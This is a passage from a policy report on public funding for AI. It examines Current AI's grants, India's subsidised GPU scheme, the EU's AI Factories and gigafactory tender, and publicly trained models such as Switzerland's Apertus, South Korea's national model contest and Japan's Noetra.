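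The paper's download figures also suggest that public support works best for specialised models. In January 2026, Hugging Face users downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1-8B about 6 million times, compared with 170,000 times for OLMo 3-7B, a nonprofit model of similar size. But CLAP, a model linking sounds with text that the nonprofit LAION built with help from public supercomputers, had 14 million downloads. Downloads are a crude measure of use, and CLAP does a much narrower job than Llama. Still, it is a good example of what public money can achieve when a project doesn't have to match the companies' spending.

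### Slow spending and small sums

Other funds have moved faster than Current AI. OpenAI's charitable arm launched a $50 million fund in September 2025 and by December had granted $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in the United States after an open call, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Humanity AI, a fund that several American foundations run together, gave out more than $18 million in May 2026. One of its awards, $3 million for public discussions about AI, starting in libraries (Ford Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*), is nearly as large as Current AI's whole first round.

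The comparison is a little unfair. OpenAI's foundation gave unrestricted money to existing organisations in one country, while Current AI had to create an institution and then work out terms for sensitive data in several countries. These differences probably explain much of Current AI's first year. They justify the small size of the first round less well, since a fund with $400 million in commitments could have supported more than four projects while it built its own products.

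Even the full $400 million would cover only about a third of the projected $1.1 billion cost of a leading training run in 2026. When TechCrunch asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir answered, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm." She is largely right about datasets. If one of the four grants were $800,000 and covered 50 languages, each language would get $16,000. That is tiny by AI companies' standards, but it could pay for the first usable recordings in a language that has none.

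Her reply works less well for Alpha Chat. Bdeir wants a public alternative that is "available to anyone, for free", like the World Wide Web, but the cost of a free chatbot grows with every user. If serving one person cost $1 a month and Current AI spent its entire $400 million on nothing else, the money would last a little over three years with 10 million users and four months with 100 million. A public chatbot that large would need a permanent source of income, or governments willing to host it for their own citizens. Offline devices such as Suno Sutra avoid part of the problem because users pay for the hardware and electricity.

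### Corporate donors

Google and Salesforce help fund Current AI, which wants to offer an alternative to products like theirs. Bdeir says of its backers, "They're not investors, they're funders", meaning that they don't expect a financial return. But a company can gain from a grant without owning any part of the result. Tan and colleagues warn that datasets and tools made by open-source communities often end up adding value to closed models. An open collection of African speech, for instance, would be as available to Google as to a start-up in Nairobi, and Google has far more chips for training models on it.

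Donors can also influence which projects a fund considers, though there is little evidence that they have steered Current AI. Google's money could help to explain why the fund favours datasets and small models, which pose little threat to Google's main business, but a simpler explanation is that Tisné's and the Charter's view of the bottleneck leads to the same priorities. Current AI has also launched a chatbot that competes, at least in principle, with Google's own. Donors' influence would be easier to judge if Current AI published what each donor gives and how it chooses projects.

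Some companies fund similar work directly. Microsoft supports Lingua Africa, which it runs with the African-language organisation Masakhane. The programme named 26 grantees in August 2026. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane names 26 grantees for Lingua Africa* (2026) describes a Tanzanian college building the first substantial dataset of the country's sign language, and a Nigerian group whose models will distinguish between dialects of Hausa. Microsoft also lists a project to build language tools for small farmers in Malawi. These projects closely resemble those Current AI supports, so a language community may not much care which fund pays, but a company can end its programme when its strategy changes.

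Anthropic went further in October 2026 and promised a 5% stake in itself to a "public benefit fund", which may focus partly on the labour market, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). A stake in a leading AI company could be worth far more than Current AI's entire budget. But a fund that holds Anthropic shares gains when Anthropic does well, so it has a reason not to fund rivals or critical audits. Unless people outside the company can direct the money, such gifts may not be accountable to the public, even if they serve it.

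### What a fund can change

A fund like Current AI can have the most influence over who is able to use AI. A device that answers offline in 22 languages reaches people whom a cheaper subscription would not, and a dataset can make speech tools possible where there were none. A fund can achieve these gains without matching the leading companies' budgets, but they depend on someone paying for upkeep after the grant ends.

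Its effect on who can build AI is smaller. Shared data and open components let universities and start-ups make specialised models they could not otherwise afford, but don't cover the cost of the years of experiments behind a frontier model. Even the full $2.5 billion, spread over five years, would give Current AI $500 million a year for all its work.

Paying for shared data and open tools does least to change who controls decisions about AI. Communities in the Amazon may gain real power over their own data, and the partners in Alpha Chat can decide how one chatbot treats its users, but neither group has a say in what OpenAI or Google trains next. Auditing tools can reveal that a company's model mistreats speakers of a particular language, but making the company fix the problem takes a regulator or a large customer.

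## Building public computing capacity

A team with good data and open tools still needs chips to train and run a model. Governments provide them in different ways. The EU buys supercomputers and allocates time on them, while India pays part of the rent on chips that private companies own. For its planned AI gigafactories, the EU intends to promise companies that it will buy computing time once they have built the data centres. The choice affects how soon the chips arrive, who can use them, and who bears the loss if they stand idle.

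### India's subsidised chips

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion, about $1.2 billion, over five years. The Mission relies mainly on cloud companies' chips and buys few itself. The companies bid an hourly price for each type of graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip used for most AI work, and those approved then offer their GPUs at the lowest price bid. The Ministry of Electronics and IT's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) put the total on offer at 34,333 in May 2025. By March 2026 it was 38,231, according to Lokmat Times (2026).

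Companies had installed only about 17,300 of these 34,333 chips by June 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

The average winning bid was ₹115 per GPU-hour in March 2025, and the government promised to pay 40% of eligible users' costs, as it told parliament's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025). That leaves ₹69 for the user, close to the ₹65 that ministers have quoted since. But the average covers weak and strong chips alike, and a team that wants to train a large model pays more:

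| GPU | Winning bid per hour, May 2025 | User's price after a 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | ₹45 | ₹27 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | ₹136 | ₹82 |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) | ₹153 | ₹92 |
| Nvidia B200 | ₹323 | ₹194 |

The government quoted the same ₹92 for an H100 in July 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). At these prices, a week on a server with eight H100s costs about ₹206,000, of which a university lab would pay ₹123,000, or roughly $1,400.

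Comparisons with the market price are rough. The website AI Tech Connect puts the winning bids about 42% below market rates, though this figure is hard to check. It implies a market price of around ₹200 per GPU-hour, so a user charged ₹65 pays about a third of the market price. For an H100, a commercial rent of $2.50 an hour would be about ₹215, and the subsidised price is just over 40% of that.

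*India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) describes an online portal where start-ups, small firms, universities, students and government agencies can apply for subsidised computing time. Officials check each applicant's eligibility, the hours requested and the subsidy needed, and examine larger requests more closely. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that serving applicants in order of arrival could favour institutions that already know how to write proposals. He would give researchers working on Indian languages or AI safety a basic allocation with very little paperwork. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, complained of a seven-day limit on leases, which is a risk for anyone fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further on specialised data).

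By March 2026 the Mission had approved 190 projects. Government bodies ran 78 of them, and start-ups and small firms ran 46. The Press Information Bureau reports that the Mission also chose 12 teams from more than 500 proposals to build India's own foundation models. Sarvam AI and Soket AI each set out to train an open-source language model with 120 billion parameters. Gnani AI planned a 14-billion-parameter voice model, and Gan AI planned a 70-billion-parameter text-to-speech model.

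Sarvam's allocation was far larger than a typical research grant. Press reports collected by veda.ng put it at 4,096 H100s for six months, at a cost of ₹2.47 billion ($29 million). That is about ₹138 per GPU-hour, close to the winning bids, so the figures are plausible. The government reportedly covered ₹987 million in return for securities that may become a 1–2% stake in Sarvam. The stake would give taxpayers a return if Sarvam succeeds, but it would also make the government part-owner of one competitor in a market it wants to open up.

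It is unclear how much other model-builders pay. Sarvam reportedly received the ordinary 40% subsidy, but an unnamed source in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* said the government covers the full cost of computing for foundation models.

### Why most of India's chips stood idle

The best evidence on use comes from a letter that IndiaAI reportedly sent to its providers. Companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, and officials had assigned 12,638 of them to users. Users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the low use to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

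About four-fifths of the idle GPUs had never reached a user. This suggests that the main problem was getting chips installed and assigned, rather than users wasting their allocations. Some start-ups probably also didn't apply because they couldn't afford the price even with a 40% discount.

The government subsidises only the hours that people use, so idle chips cost the cloud companies more than they cost taxpayers. By 9 February 2026 the Mission had received ₹4.0 billion, 3.9% of its five-year budget. This subsidy rule protects public money, but companies that lose money in one round will be less willing to bid in the next.

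Subbarao thinks the Mission has concentrated on the wrong problem. "Building compute is the easy part," he told Singh. He thinks it is harder to run the machines reliably enough for researchers to plan around them, and he cited past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, an older government supercomputer. Kate's customers also want predictable access more than a lower price.

### Europe's AI Factories

The EU's AI Factories are public supercomputing centres with staff who help companies and researchers use AI. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) oversees 19 of them in 16 countries. The EU and participating countries pool money for computing through EuroHPC JU, which puts the investment in the factories at €2.6 billion. National governments match the EU's contributions. Thirteen smaller offices, called antennas, provide support elsewhere.

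The largest machine in the network is Jupiter in Germany, with about 24,000 Nvidia processors. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) lists it among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026. Alice Recoque, a French machine of the same class, is due in 2027.

Researchers, companies and public bodies apply for time on EuroHPC's machines through regular calls for proposals, and the AI Factories give start-ups and small firms free support. This lets small teams use hardware they could not afford to buy. Governments own the machines and have already paid for the chips, so they, rather than a cloud company, lose money when a machine stands idle.

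EU auditors have said little about how well this works. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors criticised the EU's wider AI policy for weak coordination, poor monitoring of funded projects and a lack of investment with measurable goals, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy*. The court's *Indicative timetable of publication of reports from January 2026 to December 2026* (2026) included the annual audit of EuroHPC's accounts but no audit of its performance. An accounts audit can establish that EuroHPC spent its money lawfully, but not how long a start-up waits for chips or whether computing time goes to people who couldn't have paid for it.

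### The gigafactory tender

On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC JU opened a tender for up to seven AI gigafactories, data centres several times larger than any AI Factory. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four sites must have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each. Together they would have at least 600,000 chips, 25 times as many as Jupiter. Groups of companies, possibly with public partners, will build and run the sites. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that the Commission hopes up to €10 billion of public money will attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

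EU law allowed governments either to help pay for the computing equipment or to guarantee that they would buy time on it, and they chose the guarantee. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU can commit to buying time worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating states must at least match that commitment.

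For example, if the equipment costs €2 billion, the EU could commit €340 million and the states would add at least €340 million. The companies would have to recover the remaining €1.32 billion, plus the cost of the buildings, from other customers. They would also have to raise all the money upfront, because governments pay only once the computing time is available. The guarantee makes borrowing easier because part of the revenue is secure.

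The EU plans to raise €10 billion in public funding for seven AI gigafactories, but it has firmly committed only about €1 billion. A further €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which all member states must approve, and the rest would come from matching national contributions. According to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, four sites could receive up to €500 million each from the EU, and three larger ones up to €1 billion each.

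Companies became less enthusiastic about the EU's AI gigafactories as the details became clearer. The European Commission said an informal call in 2025 produced 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. By June 2026 only about ten groups expected to bid, according to The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, was building a data centre without waiting for EU money. Deutsche Telekom said it would take part only if industry and government customers guaranteed demand.

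National budgets have been another obstacle. Eighteen countries signed the joint purchasing agreement, but Romania did not commit its share and lost its chance to host a site, according to *Black Sea AI Gigafactory remains without European funding* (Marinescu, 2026). Portugal has promised up to €200 million for computing time at Sines, and EuroHPC would match that amount, according to *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (The Portugal Brief, 2026).

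EuroHPC JU originally set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids. It planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the first sites running within 18 months, around mid-2028. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids was only weak evidence that companies had lost interest, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. Stan (2026) reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia, Telia and three other companies announced a joint bid for a Nordic-Baltic site in mid-November.

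On 5 November, EuroHPC JU again postponed the deadline for one of the tender's two lots, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures. The deadline for the other lot stayed at 3 December, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Evaluators can't begin comparing bids in the postponed lot until February, so some sites will probably open later than mid-2028.

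### Other countries

Programmes elsewhere range from a working public supercomputer in Britain to plans announced when governments had only begun to fund them. The African project is private, so it adds computing capacity to the continent without giving the public control over it.

| Place | Programme | Date and status |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips | Fully opened in July 2025 |
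| Canada | C$2 billion strategy for public supercomputers, private data centres and help with small firms' computing costs | Announced in December 2024 |
| Brazil | R$23 billion national AI plan, which includes a large public supercomputer | Announced in July 2024 |
| Africa | Nvidia-based data centre of Cassava Technologies in South Africa, with sites in four more countries to follow | Announced in March 2025 |

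### Dependence on American chips

A publicly owned computer can still depend on a foreign government. India's price list contains only chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon, all American companies. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help secure supplies for the gigafactories, according to european.cloud (2026). Japan's Noetra, a publicly backed industrial AI project, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that the project will remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

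If Washington stopped issuing export licences, the chips already in Jülich or Mumbai would keep working, but a public cluster would lose access to replacements and the next generation of chips, and would fall behind over a few years. That would still be serious for a programme whose money arrives in stages until the 2030s. Users of an American company's model have much less protection. During the June 2026 cut-off, Anthropic suspended the two restricted models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

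Brookings expects the United States might threaten to impose licence conditions or stricter rules in cloud contracts if middle powers built up computing capacity together. It recommends buying from several suppliers, keeping chips in reserve, and writing software that runs on different types of hardware. Reserves would help with repairs and short disruptions, but spare chips lose value quickly because a better generation appears every year or two. Buying from AMD as well as Nvidia protects against a shortage at one company, but the US government could restrict sales by both.

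American chip companies also depend on other countries, using lithography machines from Europe and memory and materials from South Korea and Japan. Brookings sees this as a reason for restraint on all sides, but advises against using these supplies as a threat. This dependence probably makes a complete cut-off less likely, though it protects less against smaller conditions that no government would risk a trade war to resist.

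Using European chips is the most direct way to reduce dependence on American ones. The ÆTHER consortium plans to use processors from the European companies Axelera and SiPearl in its gigafactory, according to ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026). SiPearl designs general-purpose processors and Axelera specialises in inference, so the consortium would probably still need American chips for large training runs. European hardware could reduce dependence sooner for running models than for training them.

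### Who profits from the public money

Critics also worry that public computing programmes enrich the companies whose power they are supposed to reduce. Part of the money spent in Europe and India goes to chip designers. Open Future also criticises the gigafactory tender for allowing global cloud companies to act as large, long-term customers. These companies could run their own services on the sites' chips, and some of the EU's sovereignty conditions might not apply to those services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already lease much of the new capacity in European data centres, partly because their contracts give the centres' owners a quick return.

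The practical reason for this arrangement is that public buyers may cover only about a third of the equipment cost, and European start-ups can't promise to rent the rest for years ahead. A contract with Microsoft could get a site built, which would give a German hospital or a Polish university local chips to use. Bidders that rely on a few large customers must also present a plan, with deadlines, for attracting a wider range of European users.

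The plan's success will depend on what happens when chips are scarce. If a cloud company holds a ten-year contract for half of a site, later European customers will have to compete for the rest, whatever the operator's intentions. EuroHPC could limit this risk by capping the share any one customer may reserve and by making the deadlines binding. Without such terms, the guarantee could help finance a data centre that mainly serves the companies that already dominate the market.

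India's scheme spreads the gains somewhat differently, bringing customers to Indian cloud providers such as Yotta and Cyfuture while competitive bidding keeps their prices down. Nvidia still sells most of the chips, but its customers include firms that might otherwise have lost the business to Amazon or Microsoft. The scheme increases competition in cloud services but does little for competition in chips.

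Open Future's more basic objection is that Europe may not need computing centres of this kind and size. By paying for them in advance, the EU encourages European AI to develop in ways that require huge clusters. India's idle GPUs show that demand doesn't appear automatically when a government announces capacity. But they are an imperfect guide to Europe, because Indian users faced slow allocation and had to pay most of the bill. A better test would be whether European users fill the AI Factories' machines and then ask for more.

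### What small allocations can achieve

Even well-run schemes may help many users without producing a frontier developer. Jupiter can supply about 210 million chip-hours a year. If 1,000 projects shared them equally, each would get the equivalent of 24 chips running all year. That is generous for a university group adapting an open model to medical records, but far too little to train a competitor to Claude or ChatGPT.

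Sarvam received a much larger allocation of 4,096 H100s. If each sustained 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for six months, together they would complete about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. That would be a serious training run, about a quarter of the 10^26 operations that Anthropic gave as the upper limit for most of its 2026 models. But OpenAI was using more than 400 times as much computing power at the end of 2025, and it could repeat its experiments continuously rather than for only six months.

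Many users don't want to build a frontier model. Kate estimates that over 60% of the Indian start-ups that request GPUs want them for inference, while only a small group trains large models over long periods. Kanishk Agrawal, a technology executive whose company mainly fine-tunes and runs existing models, told Singh that training a model from scratch is impractical for many start-ups. These companies need only a modest allocation, and they may be unable to offer a service at all without cheaper chips.

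More chips won't help much where data or skilled people are missing. Subbarao notes that nearly half of the IndiaAI Mission's budget goes to computing and only a small part to datasets. AIKosh, the Mission's data platform, has about ₹2 billion, less than 2% of the total.

Governments that want a frontier developer would have to concentrate their chips. Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, argues that India should give its subsidised GPUs to a few deserving teams, because the advantages of scale grow disproportionately at the frontier. This would give those teams a better chance of success but leave fewer GPUs for everyone else, and officials would have to judge early which teams were likely to succeed. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, similarly calls it "completely stupid" to plan the gigafactories country by country and wants a much larger, Europe-wide project.

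A rough calculation supports Mensch's point about scale. Suppose governments pay for 34% of the equipment and receive the same share of the computing time. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would control the equivalent of 34,000. If each chip did the work of four H100s, that would equal 136,000 H100s, about a ninth of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The public share of all seven sites would equal around 816,000 H100s, more than two-thirds of what Anthropic used. Even if European governments gave all their time to a single developer, that developer would have about a third less computing power than Anthropic had in 2025, and by 2028 the leading companies will probably have several times as much as they did then.

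## Training open models with public money

A government that can't afford to fund a frontier developer may still be able to train a complete language model and release it for free. Switzerland did this with Apertus in September 2025, using about a sixteenth of the 10^26 operations that Anthropic gave as the upper limit for most of its 2026 models. South Korea pays companies to compete to train models, while Singapore mostly adapts models that American and Chinese companies have already released. Companies' free models usually perform better than public ones, so a government needs a reason other than performance to train its own.

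### How the Swiss team built Apertus

Researchers at two public universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and trained it on the centre's Alps supercomputer. The model comes in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes the work in enough detail for another team to repeat it.

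The Swiss team began with public collections of web pages copied between 2013 and 2024. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. Dataset builders who obey these files usually follow the version that applied when the page was copied, so an owner who objects in 2024 may still have pages from 2019 in the training data. The team instead checked the January 2025 files for up to two million of the largest web domains and deleted blocked material from every earlier year. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

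If a site had no such file, the team treated its text as usable. The rule is stricter than common practice, but it only protects owners who know how to object. It does not protect a novelist whose book someone else has posted on an unrestricted site.

The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers, and in nine languages it removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. To keep the models from reproducing their training data, it used a method called the Goldfish loss. A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, and the team left about one token in 50 out of the model's score. Whether a token was skipped depended on the 50 before it, so a repeated passage had the same gaps each time. The researchers tested this by planting passages from old books in the training data. Even after training on a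 passage 128 times, the models reproduced it no better than passages that weren't in the training data.

The training text for Apertus covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. Many of these languages have very little text online, so the count is a better measure of what the team included than of what Apertus can speak. The team had data in 149 languages for the later stage, in which the model learns to follow instructions, and its tests covered 94 languages.

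For controversial topics, the team wrote an eleven-article Swiss AI Charter with principles such as preventing harm and keeping humans in control. It surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97% of those who took a side agreed with each principle. This is weak evidence of public control, because few people oppose preventing harm and the respondents couldn't change the text. The team plans to open the Charter to wider revision. Although the project was built for independence, it used Qwen3-32B, a freely available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rate possible answers against the Charter, then trained Apertus to prefer the higher-rated ones.

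Apertus is fully open, not just open-weight, because the team released the weights together with the training code, the scripts that rebuild the dataset, and copies of the model from different points in its training.

### What the training run cost

A standard rule gives the approximate amount of computation in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

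6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

Hernández-Cano and colleagues' more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10^24. The main run took around 6 million chip-hours, or 61 days on 4,096 chips. They think a team with a working setup would need about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity and, because of breakdowns and other overheads, about 90 days.

At a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 6 million chip-hours would cost $15 million, and 90 days on all 4,096 chips would cost $22 million. Either amount is at most 2% of the $1.1 billion projected for a leading training run in 2026. These estimates exclude salaries and the experiments a team needs to choose its methods.

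The Apertus team also could not run many experiments. Its 70-billion-parameter model improved on the smaller one by less than usual. The team suspects that it set the larger model's learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, too low. The schedule left no time to find the best value at full scale. The team also tried a less precise number format that made training 26% faster, but the model's errors rose sharply after about 300 billion tokens, and the team had to return to the earlier format.

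### How well Apertus performs

The technical report compares Apertus with models that were free to download when Apertus came out. Two are open-weight models of about its size, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. OLMo 2, from an American nonprofit, is smaller and fully open. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
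| General knowledge in 15 languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 74.6 |

The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, describes the model as competitive with top open models of its size. This is fair among fully open models, especially on multilingual tests. But Llama and Qwen, both from 2024, beat Apertus on all six tests, including questions about Switzerland in English and the four national languages. Most of the other models had extra reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions, which probably explains part of the gap in mathematics and programming.

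Apertus did better than Llama at translating Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, as measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. From Sursilvan, a regional variety of Romansh, into German, Apertus scored 37.3 and Llama 28.0. From German into Sursilvan, Apertus scored only 15.2 and Llama 11.9. Apertus could therefore help a German speaker understand a Romansh text much more reliably than it could write one.

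The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. According to CSCS (2026), it can process images and audio and is better at reasoning and using other software. Technical lead Imanol Schlag said the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The team also published Apertus Mini, 16 compact models for weaker hardware. Apertus also translates better into Romansh. *Apertus übersetzt jetzt besser ins Romanische* (2026), a Swiss trade-press report, quotes the language's umbrella organisation, Lia Rumantscha, as saying that its own translation system contributed to the gains.

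### South Korea's contest

South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project began in June 2025 with five teams. The government pays for their chips and eliminates some teams after each round. The government wanted a Korean model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading models, according to Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026).

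Naver Cloud and NC AI lost their places in January 2026. Naver, which runs the country's largest search engine, had used a ready-made component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images, and the government decided that its model wasn't independent enough. The start-up Motif Technologies then joined through an extra selection round. In August the government eliminated Motif too, although it had the best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of AI models. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the scores:

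| Team | Model | Index score | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, as Lee reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the contest's 100 points, while experts awarded up to 35 and users up to 25. Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had scored lower on usability and practical application.

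The index was worth 25 points, according to the Korean news report *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026). If the government converted index scores in proportion, Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage was worth only 2.5 points. The best and worst teams were 5 points apart in the user evaluation, so Motif could easily have lost its lead there.

These weights make sense if the government mainly wants companies and public offices to use the winning models, but they fit less well with a target defined by performance. Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. The government had declined to publish each team's scores, partly because it thought publishing them could harm the companies. Outsiders therefore cannot check the result. The government did ask Artificial Analysis about allegations that teams had tuned their models to the tests, and Artificial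 Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

A citizens' panel controlled 10 of the contest's 100 points. About 1,400 people applied to join, the government drew 200 of them at random, and 185 took part. Ryu said their votes had not changed who advanced.

The government planned to rent about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for each remaining team for six months, at about ₩40 billion ($30 million) per team. If each chip sustained 9 × 10^14 operations a second, or 40% of its rated speed, a team could do about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in that time, roughly twice the main Apertus run. This is a substantial budget for a national model but far less than the leading companies have.

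According to *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"* (안, 2026), South Korea's highest index score was still 47 by November, compared with 63 for the United States and 60 for China. Taken literally, the 95% target would require a score of about 60. Motif's 47 is 75% of the American score, and Upstage's 37, the best August score among the remaining teams, is 59%. Index points don't measure ability exactly, but the teams are clearly well short of the target.

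The government has responded with a second programme. From March 2027, it plans to invest ₩4.7 trillion ($3.5 billion) in a frontier model intended to compete with the leading Chinese open models, and participating companies must match the money. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that ₩3.9 trillion is for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and ₩800 billion is for training data. Data therefore gets 17% of the budget, a much larger share than the IndiaAI Mission gives India's national data platform.

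The original contest continues, with two finalists due in February 2027, and the government now wants it to produce models for industry and public services. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two academics who doubt that the country needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University says the first project was also meant to produce a frontier model, and warns that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". A fixed percentage of the leaders' performance is a poor target for a contest that lasts over a year, because the leaders keep improving during that time.

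### Japan's Noetra

Japan has put much of its effort into AI for factories and robots. Noetra, a publicly backed company with 44 investors, plans to use 27,500 Nvidia Rubin processors. That is nearly three times as many as South Korea plans to buy for its frontier programme and almost seven times the number of chips used for Apertus, and the Apertus chips were slower.

A model that controls a robot has to be trained on records of movement, force and camera images, most of which aren't on the public web. Japanese manufacturers own a lot of this data, so Noetra may have an advantage that a developer of general chatbots would lack. Free Chinese models are also less of a threat to Noetra if they haven't been trained on data from comparable machines.

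The public's gain is harder to predict. Manufacturers have good reason to keep production data private, so a fully open release like Apertus is unlikely. If only the investors can use the best models, public money will have strengthened Japanese industry without giving other companies or the public much access. The government could reduce this risk by requiring the companies it funds to make some models available to universities and small firms.

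### Five other public projects

Many public developers work with budgets much closer to Switzerland's than to South Korea's, and several start from a company's model:

| Project | Who runs it | Starting point | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| BharatGen | Indian universities led by IIT Bombay, with government money | Trained from scratch; the first Param model had 2.9 billion parameters | Hindi and English at first, then India's other official languages |
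| SEA-LION | AI Singapore, a national research programme | From scratch at first; later versions adapt Llama, Google's Gemma and Qwen | Southeast Asian languages |
| K2 | MBZUAI, a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi | K2 Think adapted Qwen in 2025; K2-V2 was trained from scratch | Reasoning, with fully open development |
| OpenEuroLLM | 20 European universities, companies and computing centres | Training from scratch on EuroHPC machines | All official EU languages and several others |
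| Latam-GPT | Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence and partners across the region | Adapts Llama 3.1 | Latin American Spanish, Portuguese and regional knowledge |

AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch, then found that it could serve the region's languages better by adapting much stronger foreign ones. In November 2025 it released a version of SEA-LION based on Qwen. MBZUAI moved in the opposite direction, starting its K2 Think series with Qwen and later replacing it with a model it trained itself, whose whole history outsiders can inspect.

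OpenEuroLLM started in February 2025 and was planned to last three years. Its budget is €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU but excluding supercomputing time. That is more than the estimated cost of the main Apertus run, but it has to support 20 organisations. Sharing the work among them trains more people, although it makes coordination harder than it was for Apertus, which involved two universities and one computing centre.

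### How people reach public models

A 70-billion-parameter model is too large for most home computers, so someone else has to run it. The Public AI Inference Utility does this for Apertus, SEA-LION and other public models. People can use a chat website, and programmers can connect their own software directly or through Hugging Face. The Utility sends each request to a server that runs the chosen model. Public and commercial partners supply the servers, and much of the computing time has been donated.

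Donations can cover much of the cost of running a model while it has few users. Generating or reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 for the large Apertus model. The model would have to process 45 trillion tokens before inference used as much computation as training. That would take more than 60 years if a million people each used 2,000 tokens a day, but less than eight months if 100 million people did. Chips work less efficiently in inference than in training, so the cost of inference would match the cost of training sooner than this.

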